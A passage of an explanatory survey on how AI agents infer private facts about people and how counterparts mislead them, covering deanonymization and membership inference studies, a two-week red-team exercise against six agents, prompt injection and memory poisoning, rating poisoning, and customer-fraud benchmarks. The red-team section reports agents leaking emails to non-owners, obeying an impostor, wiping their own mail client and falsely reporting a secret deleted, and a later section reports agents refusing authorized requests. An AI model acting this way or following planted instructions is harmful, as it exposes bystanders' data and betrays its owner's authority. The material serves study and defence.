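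The country score is less impressive than it looks because the classifier wasn't looking for places, and the separate step that flagged place names covered only English. A history written in Portuguese also points to Brazil when there are only four countries to choose from. The model tended to associate technical subjects with men and fluent English with Americans, so it took half of the women for men. It also correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over. Such inferences take some privacy from people who fit the model's stereotypes and create false profiles of those who don't.

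People can also reveal personal information while trying to keep it private. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, had a model play users in 240 conversations with a support chatbot. Each simulated user had a profile from a US health survey and instructions to treat personal information as private. Another model, given only the transcripts, could recover 33–41% of each profile's 21 attributes, and its first guess was right for 76.5% of the attributes it inferred. Exposure was not concentrated in the longer conversations. However, the model playing the users could see their profiles as it wrote, so it may have given more hints than a person would, or different ones.

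Agents can now use a person's attributes to work out who they are. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed direct identifiers such as names and links, and gave an agent with web search a description of each user based on their posts. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the others, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. These users had never tried to hide, so they were easier to identify than most people who write under a pseudonym. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' film comments into two profiles and had models match them. When the method was tuned so that 90% of its matches were right, it correctly matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. A human investigator could use the same clues, but would need hours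 for each person.

The newest models can sometimes identify a text's author without searching the web. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models a single text and asking who wrote it, with no web access or list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, although neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public. It also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and 69% of those by very active users. On the public texts, its answers were right 87% of the time when it reported a confidence of at least 25%, so someone trying to identify authors could discard the less confident answers. *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, describes how an earlier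 model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized the article's author from unpublished drafts.

This method depends on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. Claude Opus 5.5 did not name the writer of any of 91 stories by people unfamiliar to it. Most people who message a seller's agent about a keyboard have probably published too little for a model to identify them by their style, but an agent that can search the web may still find them from the details they mention.

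### From choices to preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a person's observed behaviour and estimates the reward they seem to be pursuing, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a given reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. This helps in cases like the keyboard sale, where Robb could not have written down everything he cared about. But it also works without the person's cooperation, and a survey by Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) lists it among the privacy attacks on learning systems.

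Suppose a ride-booking agent repeatedly offers a passenger the chance to arrive 10 minutes sooner for an extra $4. If she values a minute at w dollars, the offer is worth 10w − 4 dollars to her. People are not perfectly consistent, so a common model gives the probability that she accepts as

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(10w − 4))),

where β measures how consistently she follows her preferences. Take β = 1, and suppose the agent starts out thinking that w is equally likely to be $0.30 or $0.50. The offer is then worth either −$1 or +$1, and she accepts it with probability 27% or 73%. Each acceptance multiplies the odds in favour of $0.50 by 73/27, which is e, or about 2.7. After three acceptances the odds are about 20 to 1, a probability of 95%. A refusal would bring them back to about 7 to 1. She has never mentioned money, but an agent that sets prices now has reason to try charging her nearly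 $5.

The conclusion depends on the model of how people choose. If β, which measures how consistently she chooses, were twice as large and every value half as large, the model would predict exactly the same choices. Her behaviour alone therefore can't show whether her preferences are strong or her choices are consistent. It also can't show whether she chose as she did because she is well paid or because she is late for dialysis, for example.

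### What button presses showed about diagnosis

Simple models of choice can get the direction of an effect wrong. *Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019) studied 34 people with unipolar depression, 33 with bipolar disorder and 34 with neither. Participants did a two-armed bandit task, in which they repeatedly chose between two buttons with unknown chances of giving a reward, either a chocolate or a cracker. The better button gave a reward on 8% to 25% of presses and the other on 5%, and which button was better varied between the twelve 40-second blocks.

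Standard learning models assume that a reward makes people repeat what they just did. The healthy and depressed participants instead became more likely to switch buttons after a reward. An agent that interpreted each switch as a sign of dislike would have misread them.

The researchers therefore trained a neural network for each group to predict the next press, without building in that assumption. To test whether choices alone revealed a diagnosis, they held out one participant at a time, checked which group's network best predicted that person's presses, and assigned the person that group's label.

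| Actual group | Labelled healthy | Labelled depression | Labelled bipolar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (34) | 22 | 8 | 4 |
| Depression (34) | 13 | 16 | 5 |
| Bipolar (33) | 9 | 9 | 15 |

52% of the labels were right, against about 33% by chance. When the researchers tested each group separately, only the healthy group's result was clearly better than chance. So eight minutes of button presses carried some information about mental health, but far too little for a diagnosis.

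Outside the laboratory, most people have neither disorder, so more of the people the method flags would be healthy. In the table, 45 of the 67 patients and 12 of the 34 healthy people received one of the two patient labels. If 5% of an app's users had one of the disorders and these rates held, then out of 1,000 users the method would flag about 34 patients and 335 healthy people. Only 9% of the flagged users would be ill, but that is nearly double the 5% rate among all users and might be enough for an advertiser. A personal agent sees months of choices rather than the study's eight minutes, but the study can't show how much that would help. A network that predicts someone's next choice can also help an agent influence that choice.

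### What a thermostat gives away

An agent that adapts to someone reveals things about them through its actions, even if it never shares its sensor data. Taherisadr, Stavroulakis and Elmalaki (2023), in *adaPARL*, simulated a heating and cooling system that learns which temperature suits a resident who is asleep, relaxing, doing housework or out. The sensor data stay in the home, but the chosen temperature goes to a server, where an eavesdropper can see it. By sorting the temperatures into four clusters, the eavesdropper matched one resident's activities with 86% accuracy. The clusters have no labels, but one that appears every night is easy to identify as sleep.

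Mutual information measures how much a thermostat's settings reveal about what a resident is doing. If the four activities are equally likely, an observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. A thermostat with a different temperature for each activity reveals all 2 bits. One that uses the same temperature for sleep and an empty house reveals 1.5 bits, and one that never changes reveals nothing but doesn't adapt to the resident. In the simulation, the settings revealed an average of 1.45 bits across three residents.

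The simplest defence is to send a random temperature half the time. This cut the average to less than 1 bit and the clustering accuracy to 65%, but it often left the resident too hot or too cold. adaPARL changes the reward instead. Let R be the ordinary reward for comfort and I the mutual information between activities and temperatures so far. The agent receives

- R, while I is below a limit λ;
- (1 − ζ)R − ζI, once I reaches the limit.

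The weight ζ, between 0 and 1, sets how much privacy matters relative to comfort. The limit on the leak, λ, differs between residents because people with regular habits reveal more information, and reveal it sooner. With λ at 80% of the highest leak the system projects for each resident and ζ at 0.6, the leak fell to about 1 bit and the clustering accuracy to 50%, with less discomfort than under randomization.

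These figures describe single moments, but an eavesdropper sees the whole night. The system picks a temperature every six minutes, so eight hours of sleep produce 80 readings. If half of them are random, about 40 still show the true setting and the rest scatter across the range, which makes the true setting obvious. Taherisadr and colleagues mention this weakness in earlier methods, but their own limit also applies to one moment at a time.

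Other people's agents can also infer private information about someone by observing that person's agent. If a selling agent accepted lower offers whenever its owner was short of money, a buyer's agent that watched enough of its sales could estimate the owner's finances without seeing a bank statement.

### What training and memory reveal

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a system's training data. Membership can itself be sensitive, since appearing in the training data for a policy that adjusts HIV treatment suggests that a person has HIV. Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked policies whose inner workings they couldn't see. They trained similar policies on known data, then used them to train a classifier to tell from a policy's behaviour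 whether a trajectory (a sequence of states, actions and rewards) was in its training data. The classifier was right more than 84% of the time for single trajectories and 97% for groups. The data came from simulated robots in three control tasks, so these rates may not hold for agents trained on people's data.

Stored memory can leak more directly, because an agent may repeat an entry word for word. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group's shared agent that saves one scientist's methods in a common playbook and later reveals that scientist's unpublished work in a summary for a colleague. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly describes how a search over all users' pooled entries can return one user's entries to another.

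Some of these leaks are ordinary software faults. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports tests of a memory service meant to keep each group's records separate when several groups of agents work within an organization. When an agent requested a record by its identifier, the service checked only that the agent belonged to the right organization. Searches returned another group's record about 44% of the time. After a repair in May 2026, all 36 attempts by low-trust agents to fetch another group's records failed.

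Better access checks don't prevent leaks when agents are meant to share what they learn. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) presents a system that reuses one user's experience for another while keeping personal preferences separate. The paper calls for consent and safeguards in real use. Reusable experience and personal information can be hard to separate. "Get the landlord's promises in writing" is a useful lesson, but an agent that serves only one block of flats may have learned it from an identifiable neighbour's dispute. To measure such leaks, *Who Remembers What?* (2026) plants private facts in an agent's working files, such as a half-completed loan application called "form.txt", and checks whether they appear in another user's stored memory. It bases its privacy labels on individual survey responses, because one person may consider harmless a fact that another keeps private.

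Agents can also combine old records to infer something new. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tests this by spreading the pieces of a secret over several sessions. Agents disclosed less when they saw only the records that their memory system had retrieved, but this was partly because the system had missed some of the pieces, so the reduction is not in itself evidence of discretion.

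### A mathematical limit on inference

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri observe that defences for agent memory mostly rely on filters and access controls, without a formal guarantee. Differential privacy offers one, by limiting how much one person's data can change what a system outputs. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set E of possible outputs,

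P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ.

The smaller ε is, the less an observer can learn from the output about what the person's record contained. δ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails.

The simplest example has δ = 0. Suppose an agent wants to know whether its owner lives alone. The owner's phone reports the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone who lives alone as from someone who doesn't, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. An observer who began with even odds can be at most 75% sure after one report. This is the local form of differential privacy, which *Local Differential Privacy for Regret Minimization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies to learning agents. The local form adds noise before the data leave the person, so it protects them from the deployer as well.

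The agent can still learn about people in general. If a share p of them live alone, the expected share of "yes" reports is 1/4 + p/2, so the agent can estimate p by doubling the reported share and subtracting 1/2. Doubling the share also doubles its random error. When half the people live alone, the agent needs reports from four times as many people to be as accurate as it would be with honest answers.

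### Ten reports instead of one

Protection weakens as reports accumulate. If the phone reports the same bit ten times with fresh noise each time, the likelihood ratios multiply to as much as 3^10 = 59,049, and the total ε is 10 ln 3, or about 11. The ratio is that high only if all ten reports agree. The most likely outcome, eight true reports and two false ones, still gives a ratio of 3^6 = 729, which would make an observer who began with even odds 99.9% sure of the bit.

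A phone can limit what repeated reports reveal by choosing its noisy answer once and reusing it, since copies of the same answer add no information. This works only while the underlying fact stays the same. If the owner's partner moves out, the phone must either keep giving an outdated answer or draw a new one and reveal a little more. An agent that someone uses for years also observes many things that depend on the same fact, such as grocery orders and heating. Each acts as another report on it, usually with no added noise. A modest limit on what each interaction reveals can therefore leave the person with almost no protection over those years.

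An agent's memory may also lead people to reveal more over time. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) describes a loop in which a support agent mentions something it remembers, the user confirms it or lets it pass, and the memory becomes more firmly established, even if it was wrong to begin with. Across four models, memory both improved the agents' responses and increased leakage, and users could not escape the loop by refusing to answer. Most of the evidence comes from simulated users, though a small pilot with people suggested the same pattern.

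### Protecting each person from all the others

An agent that learns from many people can't personalize its actions and still satisfy the ordinary definition. If a different patient had been the fifth to use a treatment agent, the fifth set of recommendations ought to be different, and that difference reveals something about the patient. Vietri, Balle and colleagues (2020), in *Private Reinforcement Learning with PAC and Regret Guarantees*, therefore used joint differential privacy, which leaves each person's own recommendations out of the comparison. He and Zhou (2026), in *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, state it as follows. Let U and U′ be two sequences of users that differ only in user k, and let M₋ₖ be everything the learner outputs except its actions towards user k. Then for every k and every set of outputs E,

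P(M₋ₖ(U) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M₋ₖ(U′) ∈ E) + δ.

Even if all the other users pooled what they had seen, they would learn little about user k, as long as k didn't show them her own recommendations.

The privacy guarantee reduces performance, which researchers measure by regret, the total reward lost compared with the best possible policy. The upper limit on regret that He and Zhou prove has two main parts. One grows roughly as the square root of the number of users, K, as it would without privacy, and the other, which is due to privacy, grows roughly as K^(3/5). For a million users, ignoring constants, the two parts are about 1,000 and 4,000. Halving ε raises the privacy part by about 32%. The loss can be smaller in simpler problems, and in Vietri and colleagues' bounds ε affects only terms that matter less as the number of users grows. These are worst-case limits for idealized learners, so a real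 agent might lose less.

If the learner updates after every user, the first user's data enter every later update, and each use leaks more information about that user. He and Zhou's method updates once per batch. With 10,000 users in batches of 100, the first user's data enter about 100 updates instead of about 10,000, but the agent spends longer acting on old information.

Joint differential privacy leaves several gaps:

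- **The deployer.** The learner still receives everyone's raw data, as *Differentially Private Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation* (2021) makes explicit, so people have to trust whoever runs it.
- **The person's own recommendations.** The definition leaves these out, so it does nothing about an eavesdropper who watches one resident's thermostat.
- **Repeat users and bystanders.** He and Zhou's theorem assumes that each user appears once. For someone who returns ten times, the limit rises from ε to 10ε (with δ = 0). The same happens to a bystander whom ten different users write about.
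- **General patterns.** An agent can learn from other patients that three blocked afternoons a week often mean dialysis, and apply this to Mr Osei, whose data it never trained on.

### Taking data back

If a system is trained with differential privacy and a small ε, withdrawing one person's data would make little difference, because the system would have been almost the same without it. But the developer has to build in that protection before training. Deleting the original text afterwards does not help, because writing removed from the internet stays in the weights of existing models, which can still identify its author, as Desai and colleagues note.

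Deleting a fact from an agent's memory can also fail because the fact often exists in several forms. *MemLeak* (2026) tests agents that keep both text and images. It measures the share of facts that an agent has forgotten in one form but still reveals when questions probe the other. For example, a user might have an agent delete a note that she uses a wheelchair while it keeps a holiday photo that shows the chair.

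Inferred data are harder still to withdraw, because people can't easily ask a company to erase a conclusion they don't know it has drawn. Zaman and Garimella cite legal scholars who argue that privacy law overlooks the risks of such data. Suppose Mr Osei's agent has saved the note "avoid afternoons, probably ill", and he then deletes the old calendar entries behind it. The note remains, and unless the agent recorded the note's source, nothing links it to the deleted entries.

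## How people mislead and exploit agents

Mr Osei's agent saved the note "avoid afternoons, probably ill" after an honest inference. A stranger could also try to plant a false note, for example by writing to the agent that Mr Osei now wants all his appointments in the afternoon. Whether the agent accepts this is a matter of security, which for an agent means staying under its owner's authority when other people want something else.

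### Security, reliability and good values

An agent's average failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to its security, because attackers choose which cases it faces. If an agent mishandles one kind of request in 1,000, its ordinary users will rarely notice, but an attacker who discovers that kind of request can make it again and again.

Good values don't make an agent secure. An honest, polite and competent agent may still give access to its owner's mailbox to a stranger who describes a convincing emergency, and the stranger can even exploit its kindness. A secure agent can also do harm by faithfully serving an owner who cheats people.

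In customer service, the company owns the agent and customers are counterparts. A customer may ask for any refund, but the agent may grant only those that the company's policy allows. A customer who talks the agent into breaking that policy has therefore breached security, even without tampering with the software.

### Names, identity and authority

Displayed identity is the name on a message, which the sender can often change. Verified identity is one that a system outside the conversation has confirmed, for example with a password or a permanent account number. Authority is what a person may tell the agent to do. Robb's buyer would have had no authority to lower the price of the keyboard even if he or she had shown a passport. An owner who has lost access to her accounts still has authority but can't prove it.

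Pai and Xian (2026) write in *FraudBench*, a test of banking agents, that "authentication is not authorization". The crimes they simulate include the use of money mules, who move stolen money through their own accounts. A mule can pass every identity check because the account is theirs.

Many agents can't make these distinctions because the software around the model doesn't pass on the necessary information. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traced the code of OpenClaw and three related open-source programs that connect models to chat services and tools. None of the four gives the model a stable identifier for the sender or a list of what the sender may do. One tracks such an identifier internally but drops it before the message reaches the model. OpenClaw's security policy assumes "one trusted operator", which suits an assistant that only its owner can reach, but not an agent with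 an email account that anyone can write to.

### Two weeks of trying to break six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave twenty AI researchers two weeks to try to misuse six OpenClaw agents and make them fail. The researchers dealt with the agents mostly as counterparts. Four agents, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents ran around the clock on virtual machines with 20 gigabytes of storage each. They could use email and the chat service Discord, run any command on their machines, and rewrite the files that held their memory and instructions.

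One researcher told Ash that he urgently needed some emails and accused it of breaching privacy. Ash apologized and sent him a list of 124 emails with their senders and subjects, though most had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, it sent nine emails unrelated to him.

To test Jarvis, the team planted a fictional owner's social security number, bank account number and medical details in ordinary emails. Jarvis refused a researcher's direct request for the social security number, but sent the whole email unredacted when the researcher asked for that instead. The refusal evidently depended on how the request was worded, since the researcher had no right to either the number or the email and a check on authority would have stopped both requests.

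Another researcher, who was not Ash's owner, gave it a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete her email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it wiped its own mail client, which its owner then had to reinstall by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's server.

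A researcher also fooled Ash by taking the name of its owner, Chris, on Discord. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account number was still the researcher's and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the name, deleted its memory and instruction files, and reassigned administrative access. After the two weeks were over, another researcher took Chris's name and got Ash to email its contacts an invented accusation against a named but fictional person. A real person in his place would have been a bystander with no way of knowing why strangers thought him dangerous.

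Ash was also vulnerable when it had done something wrong. It had named six researchers in a public post without their consent, and one of them kept rejecting its remedies as insufficient until it had removed the names from its memory files and agreed to leave the server. It announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but each time it answered the next person who wrote, and a short message from Chris was enough to make it stay.

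Some attacks only used up resources. Ten emails with large attachments stopped a mail server from working. Ash and Flux kept talking for at least nine days because a counterpart had told them to answer each other. Two of the eleven main cases involved no attacker. In one, Quinn's answers on politically sensitive subjects kept breaking off with an error, which Shapira and colleagues attribute to the model's provider. In the other, Doug taught Mira how to download research papers.

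The agents withstood five further tests:

- One agent refused to spread a malicious announcement to other agents, whether the instructions came as encoded text, inside an image or as fake system commands.
- An agent refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even as a harmless exercise.
- Jarvis refused to alter stored emails, although it had technical access to them.
- Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, saw that Mira had complied with the same request, and warned it. Mira said it would stop.
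- Doug and Mira rejected an email from a man who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts.

The last success was partly luck. The agents checked the man's story by asking the Discord account he said an impostor controlled, but a real impostor would have given the same reassuring answer. They also rejected every other proof he offered, so they would have turned away an owner who really had lost the account.

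The agents generally recognized requests that looked like attacks, but they often failed to recognize unauthorized requests that looked ordinary. The study can't show how often either happens, because Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures and left many unsuccessful attempts unrecorded. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The published cases would look much the same whether one attempt in three had worked or one in 300. The results also can't be used to rank the two models, because the six agents didn't all face the same tests. Few companies would let an agent run commands without restriction, so the damage in an ordinary deployment might be smaller.

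### Instructions hidden in data

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The attacker may send the text to the agent directly or leave it where the agent will find it, such as in a shared document, an invoice or a web page. A single web page can reach many agents whose owners the attacker doesn't know.

Agents can obey instructions planted in the material they read because the owner's instructions, the buyer's message and the contents of a web page all reach the language model as one sequence of text. A conventional database can store a customer's name in a field that it never runs as a command, but a language model has no such field. It has to interpret a document to summarize it, and it also follows instructions by interpreting text. Developers train models to give some parts of the sequence more weight than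 others, which makes a model less likely to obey a planted instruction but doesn't rule it out.

An ordinary lie gives an agent bad information but leaves the decision to it, while prompt injection tries to make the decision for it. For example, a buyer who falsely says that a keyboard arrived broken is telling an ordinary lie, but if his message includes a forged order from the owner, he is using prompt injection. Many attacks combine the two.

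### How one bad interaction becomes a lasting one

A planted instruction does more damage once an agent saves it to memory, because it can then affect every later conversation until somebody finds it. If an agent holds 50 conversations a day and its owner finds the instruction after 30 days, the instruction could have affected 1,500 conversations instead of one.

The note need not look suspicious. In another case from Shapira and colleagues, a researcher suggested that he and Ash write a "constitution" for their Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the document. He later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways, and a list of banned members. Ash then tried to talk other agents into shutting down and removed people from the server. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked. An owner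 who inspected Ash's memory would have found only a link, and deleting it would not have removed the other agent's copy.

Attackers can also corrupt the feedback from which an agent learns. Suppose a selling agent has two ways of handling pickups, and it uses whichever has the higher average rating from buyers. Asking the owner first averages 4.0 stars over 100 ratings, because fewer buyers make a wasted trip. Agreeing at once averages 3.5. Someone who wants quick access to sellers' addresses now submits 21 one-star ratings for asking first. The average becomes

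(100 × 4.0 + 21 × 1) / 121 ≈ 3.48,

and the agent stops asking. From then on it collects no new ratings for asking first, so honest buyers never get the chance to correct the average. An agent that occasionally tried the lower-rated option would recover eventually, at the cost of some worse pickups along the way. If the deployer retrains the model on such ratings, the change reaches other owners too.

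Poisoned feedback is hard to filter out because counterparts also have legitimate complaints. A burst of one-star ratings may come from one attacker or from 21 people who waited too long for an answer. A deployer that discards unusual ratings will lose some honest ones.

### Customers who want more than the rules allow

Companies have a commercial reason to measure how well service agents resist pressure, and researchers have built several tests with simulated customers. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) used 20 airline tasks in which the customer requests something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a ticket that can't be cancelled. One group of language models analysed the policy, planned a false story and selected which facts to leave out, and another model then talked to the agent. This simulated customer succeeded in 70% of attempts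 against an agent running on GPT-4o.

A customer who just asked for the forbidden thing, with no strategy, succeeded in 42.5% of attempts. Much of the problem was therefore reliability, since the agent often broke the rules without being deceived. The planned attack raised the success rate by 27.5 percentage points. Planning mattered less in 30 retail tasks, where the rule was to authenticate customers before taking sensitive actions. Under the planned attack, the GPT-4o agent broke that rule in 2.5% of attempts, though an agent based on Qwen2.5 broke it in about 32%. Authentication is a single step that an agent can check, whereas the airline's rules depend on facts a customer can lie about, such as the fare and the reason for cancelling.

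Real customers seldom have the company's internal policy in front of them. Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACT-Bench*, therefore hid it from their simulated customer, who had a prepared story and changed tactics according to the agent's replies. The retail agent had 33 tools, and its instructions explicitly prohibited what the customer wanted. In a second version, the customer first asked for help with an unrelated and entirely proper task, then began the attack in the same conversation. The failure rates were:

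| Agent's model | Attack alone | After an honest task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47% | 64% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 64% |

These rates overstate how often customers got an agent to grant a forbidden request, because they also include failures to provide a permitted alternative, which the customer asks for after giving up on the forbidden request. A shop has reason to care about both kinds of failure, since an agent that keeps distrusting a customer for the rest of the conversation loses business.

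The effect of the honest task is harder to explain by other causes. Conversations of similar length without an honest task had lower failure rates, and repeating the whole policy just before the attack made no difference for the two models that Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested this way. They attribute the effect to trust built up during the first task. A human clerk might also relax with a pleasant customer, but getting help with one order doesn't give a customer authority over a different order.

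Banking agents did no better. In Pai and Xian's test, four agents withstood between 49% and 65% of 107 attempted frauds. Money mule schemes were the hardest to stop, and no agent stopped more than two of the nine. These agents were given the relevant bank policies automatically. When the strongest agent, Gemini 3.6 Flash, had to find the policies itself among 698 documents, its score fell from 64.5% to 51%. The results are preliminary, since each fraud ran only once per agent and a small language model did the grading. The test also included no honest customers, so it doesn't measure how many of them a more cautious agent would turn away. Both researchers work for a company that sells agent software.

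Whether an agent complies also depends on what the customer asks for. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested customer-service agents with six kinds of openly malicious goals. The agents complied only with financial fraud, such as undeserved refunds and store credit, and never with the other five, which included abusive messages and mass deletion of records. Optimized attacks raised the success rate for financial fraud to 95% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2. The paper's explanation is that honest and fraudulent refunds use the same tool, so the action itself looks innocent.

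### When owners mislead their own agents

Owners, too, sometimes have a reason to deceive an agent, even one that works entirely for them. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied people who each tell a learning agent what they want and let the agents play a game against each other repeatedly. Each agent minimizes regret, meaning that over time it does about as well as if it had always played the single action that was best in hindsight. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that in many games, owners can do better by misleading their own agents about what they want.

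One of their examples has two firms that sell the same product. Here it is with the prices and quantities multiplied by 24, to give rounder numbers. Two bakeries make the same cake at a cost of $12 each. If they bake q₁ and q₂ cakes a day, every cake sells for 24 − q₁ − q₂ dollars. Each baker tells an agent what a cake costs to make, and the agent learns how many to bake. If the reported costs are x₁ and x₂, the agents' average output settles at the point where neither could do better, by its reported cost, by changing its own quantity:

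q₁ = (24 + x₂ − 2x₁)/3 and q₂ = (24 + x₁ − 2x₂)/3.

With honest reports of $12, each agent bakes 4 cakes, the price is $16 and each bakery makes a profit of 4 × (16 − 12) = $16. Now suppose the first baker reports x while the second stays honest. The first agent bakes 12 − 2x/3 cakes, the second bakes x/3, and the price is 12 + x/3. The first bakery's true profit is

(12 − 2x/3) × (x/3),

which is highest at x = 9. So the baker does best by telling the agent that a $12 cake costs $9.

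| Reported costs | Cakes baked | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 and $12 | 4 and 4 | $16 | $16 and $16 |
| $9 and $12 | 6 and 3 | $15 | $18 and $9 |
| $9.60 and $9.60 | 4.8 and 4.8 | $14.40 | $11.52 and $11.52 |

The lie works because the second agent adapts. When the first agent floods the market, the second cuts back, which more than makes up for the lower price. The first agent would not have found this strategy by itself because it treats its rival's output as fixed, whereas the baker can anticipate the rival's reaction.

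The second baker can lie as well. The last row of the table shows the outcome when both choose their reports in their own interest. Neither can gain by changing only their own report, but both earn less than they would if both were honest, and customers get cheaper cakes. In some other games, both owners are better off when both misreport, and in games like matching pennies they are no better or worse off than if both were honest.

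The baker's lie is not an attack under the definition of security used here. Bakers have the authority to give their own agents odd instructions. The rival's agent stays under its owner's control and responds to cakes that really exist. The rival loses $7 a day, but an aggressive competitor without any software could cause the same loss.

The baker deceives only a program that acts for the baker, whereas fake ratings deceive a deployer that takes them as reports of real experience. This distinguishes the two cases, even though both use false information to exploit another agent's learning rule. If the company running the agents also used the reported costs to decide on loans, the baker's report would be fraud.

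Owners can sometimes get around a deployer's limits by misreporting their preferences to the agent. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) describes a bidding agent that may bid at most 40% of the value its owner reports, when the best bid is 50% of the true value. An owner who values the item at 100 can report 125, which lets the agent bid 50. If the cap exists to keep owners from overspending, she has given up a protection of her own, but if it exists to protect other people, she has exceeded her authority. Dube sees the same incentive behind attempts to talk language models out of their safety rules.

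Dube proves that the most an owner can gain by misreporting is the difference in payoff between what the agent does on an honest report and the best action that any report could have produced. An honest report is therefore optimal exactly when it already leads the agent to take that action. Dube presents this as a generalization of Kolumbus and Nisan's results on auctions, but the proof holds the other agents' behaviour fixed, so it doesn't cover the bakery example, where 4 cakes is already the best response to a rival's 4 and lying still earns $2 more.

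Designers can sometimes remove the incentive to mislead an agent. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) constructs repeated auctions in which the amount a bidder gains by misreporting to their own bidding agent shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

### Would better models remove these failures?

Better engineering could probably fix some of the failures, which Shapira and colleagues call contingent. Two possible fixes don't require a better model. If Ash had had a tool for deleting a single email, it would have had no reason to wipe its mail client. If its instructions had included its owner's permanent account number, it could have spotted the person posing as Chris in any Discord channel.

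In other cases, a better model doesn't help unless it also gets more information. Siu and colleagues built 135 pairs of scenarios to test this. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but the agent should carry it out in one and refuse in the other, for example because a verified colleague wrote the document in the first and an outsider wrote it in the second. If the model isn't told what differs, it receives identical text both times. If it acts on that text with probability p, its chance of getting both scenarios right is p(1 − p), which is at most 25%, however capable the model is. Ten models got both right in an average of 5.8% of pairs and carried out both requests in 55%.

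When the software labelled each document with its author and listed what the user was allowed to do, the average rose to 49%. Models can therefore make some use of labels, which counts against the strongest form of Shapira and colleagues' claim, that instructions and data in a single stream of tokens are "fundamentally indistinguishable". Later models may well use labels better.

But the label and any written rule are only more text in the same stream. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) adds principles to an OpenClaw agent's instruction file, such as "Framing does not determine risk." The model may or may not follow such a rule each time, and attackers can try again. In Nakash and colleagues' airline test, the share of tasks on which the planned attack worked rose from 70% with one attempt to 85% with four. Better models can lower the rate, but a guarantee requires a check outside the model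 that the text can't influence.

Such a check doesn't make a good agent by itself. Siu and colleagues calculated that even if software blocked every unauthorized action, the models would have got only 63% of pairs right. This is because they failed to carry out the other 37% of authorized requests, often on the grounds that the material was sensitive. Better models would help most by carrying out more of these requests. An owner whose agent keeps refusing legitimate work will be tempted to loosen its restrictions.

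Neither remedy deals with a lie that nobody can check. A customer who falsely claims that a parcel arrived empty can send the same message as one who is telling the truth, and a human clerk couldn't tell them apart either. Shops have long accepted some losses of this kind and limited them with rules such as a maximum refund.

Attackers will also have better models. In Nakash and colleagues' airline test, GPT-4o playing the customer succeeded in 68.5% of attempts on average against five agents, compared with 50% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Qwen2.5 was almost as good an attacker as GPT-4o but was the easiest of the five agents to exploit.

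## What counts as manipulation by a learning agent

A customer may lie to a shop's agent to change what it does, but agents also change what people do. A deployer can try the same approach on thousands of people and keep it if it works. The approaches that work include both honest argument and manipulation. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason, rather than by giving reasons.

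### Persuasion, deception, coercion and nudging

Suppose an agent that is selling a keyboard wants a hesitant buyer to pay $70. It could use several kinds of influence:

- Rational persuasion gives him relevant facts and sound reasons. The agent shows him that shops charge $110 for the same model.
- Deception gives him a false belief. The agent invents a second buyer who is coming at six.
- Coercion leaves him only one acceptable option. The agent threatens to forward his private messages to his employer unless he pays.
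- Nudging changes how his options look without removing any. The agent sends him an offer form with $70 already filled in.
- Manipulation can work without a lie or a threat. The agent has noticed that he worries more late at night, so it waits until midnight and asks how he would feel if he missed out.

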